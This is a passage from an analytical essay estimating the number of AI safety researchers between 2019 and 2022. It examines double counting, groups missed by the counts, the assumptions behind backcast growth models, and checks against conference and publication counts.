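McAleese's estimate of 20 is harder to reconstruct. He based it partly on a count of people who had written OpenAI's safety papers. Jacob Hilton's list of the company's recent alignment research included InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow users' instructions. A count that accepts InstructGPT as safety research will include people from the practical half of the team, while one limited to research on systems beyond human supervision will find far fewer authors. McAleese could have reached 20 by accepting some of the practical work, or by accepting all of it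 but missing people who had not published. His range of 5 to 50 allows for either rule, since the bottom is close to the size of the scalable team and the top would cover all 45 alignment and policy researchers.

For 2025 he counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. That would exclude people who improve a product's behaviour as part of a wider job, and could produce a figure as low as 15. The team may also have shrunk by then.

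The two figures for July 2023 show how much a count depends on the rule for whom to include. After ChatGPT's success, practical alignment became a large project across many teams. Leike told Filan that it probably involved more than a hundred people, or even hundreds. The superalignment team, which had taken over the scalable work, had about 20 people. A count of "the alignment team" alone would have fallen from 30 to 20 in a year. If Aschenbrenner's 7 was right, the scalable group had almost tripled in four months, and the practical work had grown several times over since 2022.

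A count of everyone whose work was useful for reducing existential risk would have been larger still. In 2022 Jacob Hilton thought seven OpenAI teams, including Security and Human Data, were doing work that seemed useful for this. He did not estimate how many people were on those teams.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025

A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was surprised that McAleese had found so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30). McAleese replied that one of his methods was to estimate FTEs from a company's research agendas and outputs. He counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and knew of only a few at each company. He acknowledged that his estimates might be too low because both companies had grown rapidly. Another reader thought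 Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

A research agenda is weak evidence of staff numbers, since five people or fifty could be working on the same topics. Looking for full-time teams also makes the estimate too low where many people spend some of their time on safety, a weakness McAleese recognised. If 50 people at Google DeepMind each spent 40% of their time on safety, they would add 20 FTEs to his 30. His 2022 estimates for large companies could have the same error, because he had no complete staff lists for them either.

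### The argument over a narrow count

One commenter objected that the 80,000 Hours estimate discounted people doing technically indistinguishable work. For example, two doctoral students might independently develop the same method for finding out what a neural network has learned, one having chosen the subject because of existential risk and the other out of curiosity. A count by motive would include only the first, even though both students' papers would be equally useful to anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

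The commenter also doubted that anyone knew which work would reduce the risk most. They said there was little consensus, and that some of it probably came from the community's insularity. If so, the line between direct and indirect work partly reflects that community's opinions about what will help.

The commenter also worried that a narrow count could give readers an "us-vs-them" mindset, or suggest that the growing number of AI researchers who were becoming concerned about existential risk on their own didn't count. These are reasons to present the number carefully, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

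The case for a narrow count is that a broad one can't measure how much attention the specific problem gets. A broad count of OpenAI in July 2023 would have included at least 120 people, at most one in six of them on the superalignment team. If ten members of that team had moved to making ChatGPT more polite, the broad total would have stayed the same. The two kinds of work also differed technically. ChatGPT's alignment relied heavily on human feedback, and Leike shared a common view that this method would not scale, because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing.

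Comparisons with other research efforts also call for a narrow count. One reader asked Hilton how many people should be working on the problem, since it was unclear whether 80,000 Hours wanted 500 or 500,000. McAleese later suggested a minimum of a few thousand FTEs, based on past projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he put at about 3,000 researchers. He got the figures from ChatGPT with web search. The 3,000 figure covers one project, not all of genetics, so comparing it with everyone who works on AI reliability would be misleading.

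Both sides have a point. The two students are a reason not to sort people by motive, and the OpenAI example supports sorting research by the problem it addresses. A count could satisfy much of both views by including everyone working on how to supervise systems more capable than people, whatever their reasons. Some cases would still be difficult. Leike hoped his team's techniques would help align GPT-5, partly to test whether they worked, so the same research could serve both a current product and a future superintelligence.

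Nobody published a 2022 count as broad as the one the commenter's argument implies. Hilton meant his interval of 200 to 1,000 to allow for a range of plausible definitions, but he had already decided to exclude indirect work, so the interval probably doesn't extend to that broader count.

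## People counted twice and people missed

Even with an agreed definition, a count can include the same person twice or miss a whole research group. Hilton said his AI Watch estimate could be too low if the database lacked some organisations, and too high if it counted people more than once or included people who had left the field. He did not estimate the size of either error.

### One person, two entries

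Adding up the staff of each organisation can count people twice, because some work at more than one. In 2022 Andrew Critch was one of the two people at Encultured AI and also a researcher at CHAI, and McAleese's table has a row for each organisation. Critch now works at CHAI about one day a week. If he did the same in 2022, he should have added about 0.2 FTE to CHAI's row, but anyone counting names on the two staff pages would have counted him twice.

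The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge, have a similar overlap. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Mauricio noticed that one of the five people on a Leverhulme web page was already in the count for CSER. McAleese found 21 research fellows at Leverhulme, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and counted only four.

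Training programmes cause duplicates because their mentors usually have jobs at other organisations. Kwa thought that SERI MATS had about six mentors in the summer of 2022, and a separate row for the programme could have counted them again. Shared offices can also cause duplicates. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counts 18 FTEs for Constellation in Berkeley and 10 for LISA in London and its related programmes. Both centres house researchers from other organisations, and any of them included in the 28 FTEs may also be counted in their employers' rows.

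When a researcher changes jobs, their old entry can remain in a count. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, one of its vice-presidents, was leaving. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* named ten other people who left around the same time. One commenter later calculated that 90% of the people under discussion had joined Anthropic, which would be ten of the eleven.

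Not all ten were safety researchers, but ten is a lot compared with McAleese's 2022 estimates of 20 people at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. He based the OpenAI figure partly on who wrote its safety papers, and did not say how far back he looked. If he included papers from 2020, he may have counted some of Anthropic's founders at both companies. Conversely, someone counting from staff pages in April 2021 would have missed all ten, because they had left OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce itself until May.

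The duplicate checks in AI Watch's code run on one organisation at a time, so they would not catch a person with entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The surname check would also flag Dario and Daniela Amodei as a possible duplicate, although they are brother and sister. Counting distinct names across the whole database would prevent double counting if contributors always spelled each name the same way, but Hilton worked through AI Watch by organisation.

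A whole organisation can also appear twice. McAleese's 2025 list originally had two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. After a reader asked about this, McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced them with a single row of 30. The correction removed 20 FTEs, about 3% of the total.

### The Alignment Forum row

The best-documented case of double counting is in McAleese's first table, which had a row for the Alignment Forum alongside the rows for employers. The table behind his growth model still has a row for the forum, with 50 people, probably the original figure. He had already subtracted people who had accounts on both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, but a forum author who worked at DeepMind could still be counted under both the forum and DeepMind.

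Kwa checked who wrote the year's top posts. Paul Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind, and the pseudonymous author janus at Conjecture. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder that McAleese had just added to his non-technical table. Kwa named eight authors and thought McAleese had counted four or five of them twice.

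McAleese then went through the authors himself and replaced the row with "Other", which had about 80 people. So the row grew by 30 even though he was removing duplicates, because the check also turned up people who had not been in the table. If the old row did have 50 people, the number of additions depends on how many of them were duplicates:

| Share of the old row that was duplicated | People left after removing duplicates | Additions needed to reach 80 |
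|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 35 |
| 30% | 35 | 45 |
| 50% | 25 | 55 |

Some of the additions were already in the table, because McAleese also merged an existing row for independent researchers into "Other". The size of that row is unknown.

His figures on posting suggest that the middle row is about right. He fitted Lotka's law to them, which has the number of authors dropping steeply as the number of posts per author rises. In his worked example, about 80 people had posted once, 16 twice and 6 three times. Continuing that series gives about 115 authors in six months. If 80 of them worked for none of the listed organisations, the other 35, or 30%, worked for at least one. That is lower than Kwa's four or five out of eight, but prolific authors are probably more likely to have research jobs.

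This calculation is unreliable because McAleese also describes the 80 people as everyone who posted in those six months. If so, none of them could have worked at a listed organisation, which contradicts Kwa's examples.

### Groups missing from the 2022 table

McAleese's 2025 list gives each group's founding year, which shows which groups he could have included in 2022. Twenty entries on the technical list have founding years of 2022 or earlier but no row in the 2022 technical table. Their 2025 sizes add up to 143 FTEs.

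| Type | Entries, with FTEs in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Bau 12, Sharon Li 10, Yaodong Yang 10, Dawn Song 5, Max Tegmark 5, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team 5, He He 4, Scott Niekum 4, Roman Yampolskiy 1 | 76 |
| Other organisations | EleutherAI 5, Dovetail Research 5, PIBBSS 5, Lakera 3, CORAL 2 | 20 |
| Probably in the 2022 count under another heading | MATS 20, Constellation 18, Epoch AI 5, Truthful AI 3, Stephen Byrnes 1 | 47 |

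The people in the last row may not have been missing. MATS fellows and Byrnes, an independent forum author, would have belonged in "Other". Epoch AI was in the non-technical table. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Constellation housed people from groups that already had rows. Matching groups by name can also make counted groups look missing. For example, the 2025 list has an entry for Vincent Conitzer, who leads the Carnegie Mellon lab that McAleese had added to the 2022 table.

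Leaving out the last row reduces the 143 FTEs to 96. That is still too high for 2022, because groups with 42 of those FTEs were founded that year and some may not have existed by September. The older groups have the other 54, and they may have grown since. The 20 groups in both lists grew from 195 people to 248, and scaling the 54 down in the same proportion gives a little over 40. The 2022 table therefore seems to have omitted between 40 and 96 people at these groups.

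Most of those missed were at universities, and some may have been left out because of McAleese's 2022 definition. A professor who studies how models handle unfamiliar data, for example, might not have met it even if McAleese had known about the professor's group. He could also easily have overlooked EleutherAI, a two-year-old research collective that grew out of an online chat server.

### Students, companies and other countries

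Interns are easy to miss because, as AI Watch notes, most organisations don't list them on their team pages. CHAI, however, listed all 11 of its interns. Someone working from team pages could therefore count every intern at one organisation and none at another.

A forum-based list doesn't entirely solve this. One LessWrong reader expected most people in SERI MATS to have LessWrong accounts but not yet Alignment Forum accounts. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* found that AI Watch had no entries for Mark Xu, Rebecca Gorman, Vivek Hebbar or Quintin Pope, and said that many missing researchers were MATS mentors.

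Large companies rarely disclose who is on their safety teams, so McAleese could have missed people at DeepMind and OpenAI whose work was unpublished. His final table also has no rows for Google Brain or Meta.

The 2022 table lists no groups in Asia. The 2025 technical list includes only one group in China, Yang's group at Peking University. A CHAI researcher told McAleese that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly described their work as AI safety. McAleese had looked for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. It is unclear how many of the missing Chinese groups were active in 2022.

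### Which error is larger

McAleese probably missed more people than he counted twice in his 2022 technical total. He checked the forum authors one by one, so the remaining duplicates would mostly be people with jobs in two rows, like Critch, or Berkeley students who belonged to both CHAI and Steinhardt's group. A dozen seems a generous estimate for these. Subtracting 12 from 277 and adding the 40 to 96 missing people gives a total of about 305 to 360, before any allowance for Google Brain, Meta or groups in Asia.

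Whether the omissions far outnumber the duplicates depends mainly on the university groups. Without them, the known omissions are at most 20 people, not many more than the duplicates. An undercount still seems more likely than not, because readers can spot a duplicate in a published table much more easily than a missing group. The CHAI researcher expected undercounting to dominate in the 2025 list as well, and said that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with the 10 McAleese gave it.

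The total of 277 may still not be too low, because some of the 80 people in "Other" may not have worked full-time. Leech's earlier figures would imply that only about 31 did, which alone would make up for leaving out nearly 50 people elsewhere.

It is harder to judge whether AI Watch's total is too high or too low. Missing end dates raise it because former staff are still counted, and missing organisations lower it, but nobody has published a figure for how many former staff the database includes.

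### What a list of names would fix

A list with one entry per person would prevent most double counting. Critch would appear once, with his time divided between two employers, and someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would be listed only at Anthropic. Readers could also check whether particular people were missing, which they can't do with a table entry like "DeepMind: 20".

Comparing two lists of names would also allow an estimate of how many people were on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Leech had 94 names from the Alignment Forum and about 110 from Larks's review. If 60 people were on both lists, the forum list included 60 of the 110 people in the review, or 55%. Assuming it included the same share of the whole field, the total would be 94 ÷ 0.55, or about 170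 people. With 40 names in common, the estimate would be about 260.

Nobody has published the actual overlap between the two lists. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Forum authors were probably more likely than other researchers to appear in Larks's review, which would make the estimate too low.

AI Watch is the nearest thing to such a list, and it is necessarily incomplete. Its informal policy is to remove someone on request if they have a good reason and the information isn't easy to find elsewhere. Its example is someone moving into mental health work who doesn't want future clients to look them up. This is reasonable, but other public sources would also miss the people removed under it. Pseudonyms are another obstacle. Kwa knew where janus worked but not where nostalgebraist, another leading author, worked, so he couldn't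 tell whether nostalgebraist was already in the table.

Companies have reasons for not naming staff, such as keeping rivals from recruiting them, and outsiders often have to rely on people who have left. For example, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, when she reported that nearly half of its staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

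If companies published totals without names, fewer people would be missed, but some could still be counted twice. Someone the companies trusted could collect the names privately, remove the duplicates and publish only the total, but readers couldn't check it.

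## What the figures show about growth from 2019 to 2022

The field grew between 2019 and 2022, but nobody published counts for both years that used the same method, so any growth rate has to come from a model or from indirect evidence. The published figures rise from about 50 researchers in 2018 or 2020 to fewer than 100 in 2021 and 300 in 2022. Much of that increase comes from changes in who was counted.

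### The jump from 100 to 300

The best-known comparison is in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), the launch page for that year's edition. It estimates that 300 safety researchers are "now working at large AI labs", compared with fewer than 100 in the previous edition. A reader would reasonably conclude that the labs had at least tripled their safety staff in a year.

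On their slide about talent, Hogarth and Benaich describe the 300 as researchers working full-time on AI safety, without saying they work at large labs, and cite the 80,000 Hours profile. So the 300 is Hilton's August 2022 estimate for the whole world. About a third of those people worked on governance or strategy, and many of the others worked at universities and nonprofits. The earlier figure covered only long-term alignment researchers at seven organisations.

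About 200 of the people in Hilton's estimate did technical work, and nobody knows how many of them were at those seven organisations. His 90% interval for the total started at around 100, so the two published figures are consistent with zero growth.

Benaich and Hogarth give a closer match for "large AI labs" in the executive summary of the 2021 edition, which puts the number of full-time safety researchers at the major labs below 50. McAleese's 2022 estimates for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 55. Larsen and Lifland's add up to between 85 and 90, but they include all of Anthropic's technical staff. The labs' safety teams probably grew, but together they had far fewer than 300 people.

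The slide on talent has other evidence of growth. More than 750 people had taken part in an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, there were new scholarships, and the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research had opened. The course and the scholarships show growing interest, which may take years to produce full-time researchers. The slide also lists the Centre for the Governance of AI's separation from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which created a new organisation but not necessarily any new jobs. On its current web page, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) captions the slide "A small field attracts more people". The field probably did attract more people, but the two headcounts can't show how many more.

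Other pairs of figures are just as misleading. McAleese dates Vox's figure of 50 to 2020, but it probably describes 2018. Changing the date alone cuts the apparent growth rate by more than half. Hilton's two figures are also misleading as a series, because Hilton meant the second only as a better estimate.

| Figures compared | Apparent growth | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 2020, 300 in 2022 | 145% a year | The 300 includes governance |
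| 50 in 2018, 300 in 2022 | 57% a year | The 300 includes governance |
| Fewer than 100 in 2021, 300 in 2022 | At least 200% in a year | The 300 covers the whole field, including governance |
| 300 in August 2022, 400 in December 2022 | 33% in four months | Hilton combined his count with two other estimates |

The choice of starting figure also affects growth rates for later years. Growth from the 300 that 80,000 Hours still cites to McAleese's 1,100 for 2025 works out to 54% a year, compared with 40% from the revised 400.

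### Working backwards from 2022

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese avoided comparing different people's figures by making a backcast, which estimates earlier years from later data. He listed each group's size in 2022 and the year it started, and assumed that it had grown linearly from zero. CHAI, for example, started in 2016 and had 30 people in his table, so the model adds five people a year and gives 15 for 2019. He then added up the groups for each year and fitted an exponential curve to the totals, which rose by about 28% a year from 2000.

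*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a simpler assumption, that every group has been its present size since the year it started. CHAI, for example, is counted as having as many people in 2016 as it has now. The analysis covers a longer list of groups, and its curve for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

The two rates cover different periods and different lists, and neither is a rate for 2019 to 2022. We can see how much the assumption matters by applying both versions to McAleese's 2022 table of founding dates. He did not publish this comparison, but all the inputs are his.

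| Group | Started | Size in 2022 | 2019, linear growth | 2019, constant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 15 | 13.0 | 15 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 2012 | 20 | 14.0 | 20 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 30 | 15.0 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 20 | 10.0 | 20 |
| Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups | 2016 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Alignment Forum | 2018 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
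| Ten groups that started later | 2020–2022 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **237** | **80** | **160** |

If each group grew linearly to its 2022 size, the field grew from 80 people to 237 in three years, or about 44% a year. If each group's size was constant, the field grew from 160 to 237, or 14% a year. Both estimates use the same groups, founding dates and 2022 sizes, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about how group sizes changed.

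The Alignment Forum row accounts for nearly half of the gap between 80 and 160. Both assumptions fit this row worst, because a forum doesn't hire people. Some of its authors were presumably doing research before it opened in 2018, and others joined years later. Without this row, the two rates are closer, at 40% and 19%.

Correcting other errors in the table makes less difference. The table uses outdated sizes for CHAI and MIRI, which McAleese later revised, and leaves out several groups. Using his final total of 277, and treating "Other" as if it had started with the forum in 2018, gives rates of 47% and 13%. Some founding dates are also doubtful. McAleese has Krueger's group starting in 2016, but according to the State of AI Report (2021), Krueger had only recently joined the Cambridge faculty. Moving the group to 2021 raises both rates by about two percentage points. McAleese called the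 university dates rough guesses and thought the model was fairly robust to them, which seems right.

The yearly totals show another weakness of linear growth.

| Year | Linear growth | Increase | Constant size | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80 | | 160 | |
| 2020 | 107 | 33% | 168 | 5% |
| 2021 | 137 | 29% | 197 | 17% |
| 2022 | 237 | 72% | 237 | 20% |

The 72% increase in 2022 is partly an artefact of the linear model, which gives every group zero people in its first year. Anthropic and Redwood therefore have nobody in 2021 and 27 people between them in 2022. But Redwood already had ten people by October 2021, and Anthropic began with a group who had left OpenAI together. If the three groups that started in 2021 are counted at their full 2022 sizes from the start, the yearly increases become 33%, 56% and 42%. The three-year rate stays at 44%, because none of these groups existed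 in 2019.

### The 28% figure

McAleese's 28% is lower than 44%, though both assume linear growth, because his curve starts in 2000, when MIRI was the only group in the table. The 28% is a long-run average, so growth over any three-year period could be much faster or slower.

His forecasts from the model are not entirely consistent. In one place he forecasts that the number of technical researchers will rise from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, which requires about 31% growth a year. In the conclusion he forecasts a rise from about 300 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires only 16% a year. The fitted curve was below his own count for 2022, so a forecast that starts from the curve requires a larger increase to reach 1,000.

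In March 2024 someone posted *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, McAleese suggested updating the figure of 400 by the same 28% a year, which would bring it to about 580 after eighteen months. But the 400 included governance staff, whereas he had modelled only technical researchers. He also suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher. After his 2025 count, he added a link to the new total, 1,100.

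In 2025, McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs. The old model had predicted 484 for that year, about 20% too low. Much of the shortfall comes from older groups that he had missed in 2022. Without the 96 FTEs at those groups, the 2025 total would be 508, within 5% of the prediction. That is a good result for a three-year forecast, but it is evidence about growth after 2022, and the model could still be wrong about growth from 2019 to 2022.

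### What the longer list changes

The 2025 dataset could in principle give a better picture of the earlier years, because it has about 70 technical groups, while the 2022 founding-date table has 18 rows. Applying both assumptions to the 2025 dataset gives two more growth rates. Under the linear growth assumption, each group reaches its listed size in 2025, or in 2024 if it had closed by then.

| List of groups | Assumption | 2019 | 2022 | Growth a year |
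|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 table | Linear growth | 80 | 237 | 44% |
| 2022 table | Constant size | 160 | 237 | 14% |
| 2025 list | Linear growth | 57 | 132 | 32% |
| 2025 list | Constant size | 134 | 386 | 42% |

Assuming linear growth gives a higher growth rate than assuming constant group sizes with the 2022 table, but a lower one with the 2025 list. This is because the 2025 list includes many groups that started in 2021 and 2022. The constant-size version counts all of their 2025 staff as soon as they open, while the linear version spreads most of their growth over the years after 2022. The estimated rate therefore depends on the list of groups as well as the assumption, and neither assumption can safely be said to always exaggerate growth.

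McAleese's count from 2022 can be used to check the last two rows. He found 277 technical researchers, more than twice the 132 estimated by assuming linear growth but well below the 386 estimated by assuming constant sizes. Anthropic and Apart Research account for almost half of the excess in the constant-size estimate, which includes 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Apart Research in 2022. McAleese's estimates at the time were 15 and 4.

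The constant-size version also implies that growth slowed after ChatGPT's release, from 42% a year before 2022 to 16% a year between 2022 and 2025. This is hard to believe. The version counts growth only when a group opens, so it misses later hiring at groups like Anthropic.

Estimating 2022 headcounts from the 2025 lists is even less accurate for governance. The non-technical groups that had started by 2022 add up to 294 people, compared with the 86 that McAleese counted that year. Some of these groups have grown, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which went from 10 people to 40. Others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, were not in his 2022 table. For the whole field, this method gives a 2022 total of 680, nearly twice his original 363.

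### The argument over earlier years

Readers of the 2025 analysis noticed that its figures for the past looked too high. One of them, Daniel, remembered at most 30 people doing what he would have called existential risk research on AI in 2015, while McAleese's graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that this was too high and blamed the assumption that each organization's size stayed constant. He gave the example of DeepMind, which the analysis counts as having 30 FTEs in every year from 2010.

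The DeepMind figure alone can explain the disagreement. The groups in the 2025 list that existed in 2015 have 56 people, 30 of them at DeepMind. If DeepMind had only four safety researchers in 2015, the total would be 30. Assuming linear growth gives about 22, which also fits Daniel's memory. McAleese suggested that a more realistic model might start each group with one person and add people steadily, though he noted that this would be wrong for groups that grow quickly and then level off.

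Another commenter pointed out a more serious problem, that McAleese's revisions to past years were consistently upward. His 2022 model had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but his new figure for that year was more than 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese was finding people in each new search who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the 2025 total was probably an undercount too, by 50% to 100%.

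McAleese gave two possible reasons for the revisions: he had included more organisations, and he had changed the model. Their effects can be separated for 2016.

| Researchers in 2016 | Linear growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 table | 25 | 110 |
| 2025 list | 26 | 108 |

Changing the assumption more than quadruples the figure, while changing the list makes almost no difference. So the revision for 2016 is not evidence that McAleese had found many forgotten researchers, and it can't support the commenter's estimate of the undercount in 2025. The commenter's explanation works better for 2022, since McAleese had missed between 40 and 96 people at groups he later found. That undercount is 14% to 35% of his original total, which is smaller than the commenter feared.

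The 2025 list is also biased, because groups that closed early are less likely to be on it. The only closures it includes are from 2024, and Encultured AI and Ought, for example, are missing. Other small groups may have opened and closed before anyone made a list. Leaving these groups out makes the early counts too low and could make growth look faster than it was. No 2026 count seems to have corrected this or otherwise revised the 2019 to 2022 figures.

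### Checking the models against older counts

A few counts from the time can help to choose between the assumptions. The models' figures below come from the 2022 founding-date table.

| Group and date | Count from the time | Linear growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, 2018 | 46 to 77 | 54 | 160 |
| CHAI, early 2019 | 8 to 11 | 15 | 30 |
| OpenAI, end of 2020 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Alignment Forum, 2020 | 37 | 25 | 50 |
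| Redwood Research, October 2021 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

The first row is the LessWrong tally of 37 people, plus between 9 and 40 at MIRI. Assuming linear growth gives a total within that range, while assuming constant sizes gives at least twice as many people as the tally. The linear estimates are also closer for CHAI and OpenAI, though still too high for both. The forum figure of 37, from Leech's list, is about halfway between the two estimates, but it includes people who had jobs at other organisations. Only Redwood clearly fits the constant-size assumption, since it reached nearly its full size within a year.

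These comparisons make the 14% rate implausible. It would require 160 researchers in 2019, but the highest reading of the previous autumn's tally is 77, or 115 if its 38 part-timers are counted as full-time.

These figures don't establish the 44% rate, however, because the older counts may have used stricter definitions. CHAI's count, for example, rose from about 10 people in 2019 to 25 in McAleese's 2022 estimate. Without students and interns, the 2022 figure would be eight, so the centre may not have grown at all on a strict definition.

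Growth estimates for the whole field have the same uncertainty. Going from the 2018 tally to McAleese's 277 implies growth of 38% to 57% a year. If the tally's criteria were about as strict as Levin's, the better comparison is with 150, the midpoint of Levin's 2022 range, which implies 18% to 34% a year. The highest of these rates depends on comparing a strict count at the start with a generous one at the end, so the true rate is probably lower.

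### Estimates by the same person

Comparing two figures from one person avoids some of these problems, since that person probably used roughly the same definition both times. In the Twitter thread that McAleese summarised, Todd estimated that the field had about 30 researchers in 2017 and about 100 in 2022, which implies growth of 27% a year. Because the starting figure is so small, rounding it affects the growth rate, which would be 32% if the field had 25 people in 2017 and 23% if it had 35.

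Todd's later comments suggest that 27% is too low. He said that his figure of 100 had missed a year of growth. If so, it described 2021, and the rate was 35% a year. His later figure of 300 would imply 58% a year from the same starting point, but it came from a different kind of count. The 35% rate is therefore the most useful of the three, although it is an average from 2017 and depends on two numbers that Todd gave from memory. For comparison, papers on AI safety in the broad sense more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research*.

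Leech counted about 300 for 2020 and guessed 350 FTEs for 2022, which is growth of 8% a year. This rate is almost certainly too low, because his 2020 count was probably inflated. He also guessed that 600 people were working on alignment in 2022, and comparing that headcount with his 2020 count would give growth of 41% a year.

### New organisations

Founding dates provide evidence of growth that doesn't depend on guesses about how large the older groups were in 2020. Nine groups in McAleese's table started in 2021 or 2022. Together they had 69 people, a quarter of his final total of 277, and none of those jobs existed in 2020.

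If everyone else in the table had been there since 2020, the total would have risen from 208 to 277 in two years, or by 15% a year. That rate is a rough minimum, because many of the older groups were also hiring. But it could be too high if some older groups shrank, as the Future of Humanity Institute may have.

Some of the new jobs went to people who already worked in the field. Paul Christiano had run a team at OpenAI before he started the Alignment Research Center, and Shlegeris had worked at MIRI before Redwood. Anthropic's founders included about ten people from OpenAI. If, for example, 12 of the 69 had moved from older groups, the field gained 57 people, or 69 if those groups replaced them. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had about 20 safety researchers in 2022, even after the departures, so it probably replaced many of the people it lost.

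The founding dates also show that the increase in new groups began before ChatGPT. The 2025 list has 5 technical groups founded between 2018 and 2020, and 23 founded in 2021 and 2022. It has 25 from 2023 and 2024, only slightly more, although the public had become far more interested in AI. Part of the low count for 2018 to 2020 could be due to groups that closed early and are missing from the list, but about 18 would have to be missing to match the total for 2021 and 2022.

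## Checks against publications and against AI research as a whole

Evidence from papers mostly doesn't depend on staff pages or insiders' guesses. It suggests that safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole before ChatGPT's release, but it is a poor guide to how many people worked on safety.

### Safety papers at three conferences

The most useful count for these years is in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post from 2026. Its authors gathered all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

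- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Much of the work that counts as safety in the broad sense falls in the second and third classes, so the first class is fairly close to safety in the narrow sense.

| Year | Papers classed as AI safety | Share of the total | All papers accepted |
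|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |

Between 2019 and 2022, the number of safety papers grew by 75% a year, while the number of accepted papers overall grew by 23% a year. From 2020 to 2022, the rates were 36% and 17%. The 75% figure is based on only nine safety papers in 2019, and six more that year would have reduced it to 47%. Safety grew faster than the rest of machine learning from either starting year, but its exact growth rate is too unreliable to quote.

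Even a very accurate classifier could distort numbers this small. If it wrongly accepted one in 300 non-safety papers, it would produce about nine false positives in 2019, as many as the total number of safety papers counted that year, and about 16 in 2022. The model's reasoning for every paper is published, so a reader could check all 114 safety papers from these four years by hand.

The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts. The authors acknowledge that much safety research appears there, and they present their results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. Some of the increase could therefore come from people already in the field who had started submitting to conferences.

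The study also did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models proved bad at judging it. From 2020 to 2022, the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Many people who work on this topic would not have qualified for McAleese's table.

The big increase came later, with 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024. It may have lagged behind the founding of new organisations in 2021 and 2022 partly because groups need time to hire people, finish research and get it through peer review.

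### Tens of thousands of papers under a broad definition

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found far more. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, and annual output grew by 315%. Over the same period, ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million articles on AI of all kinds, with growth of 121%. Growth of 315% means that output in the last year was 4.15 times output in the first, so the yearly rates are:

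- AI safety: 4.15^(1/5) = 1.33, or 33% a year
- all AI research: 2.21^(1/5) = 1.17, or 17% a year

These rates are close to the 36% and 17% for conference papers from 2020 to 2022. Because ETO used a different classifier on a much larger collection, the similarity is some evidence that safety research was outgrowing the wider field. It is weaker evidence about the narrow field, because ETO's definition is deliberately broad, and prominent topics included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also warns that the classifier sometimes accepts articles it shouldn't.

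The institutions that publish the articles also differ from those in the headcounts. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, ranks companies by the number of safety articles their staff wrote. Microsoft and IBM are near the top, the German engineering company Robert Bosch is eighth with 93 articles, and Baidu is tenth with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

Over those years, output rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Most of the groups in McAleese's table were American or British, so a worldwide growth rate for the broad field could be well above or below theirs.

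### What a definition does to the total

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, show how much a count of papers depends on which topics are included. They used a CSET map, which groups papers that cite each other into clusters, to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system learns what its goal should be instead of being given one.

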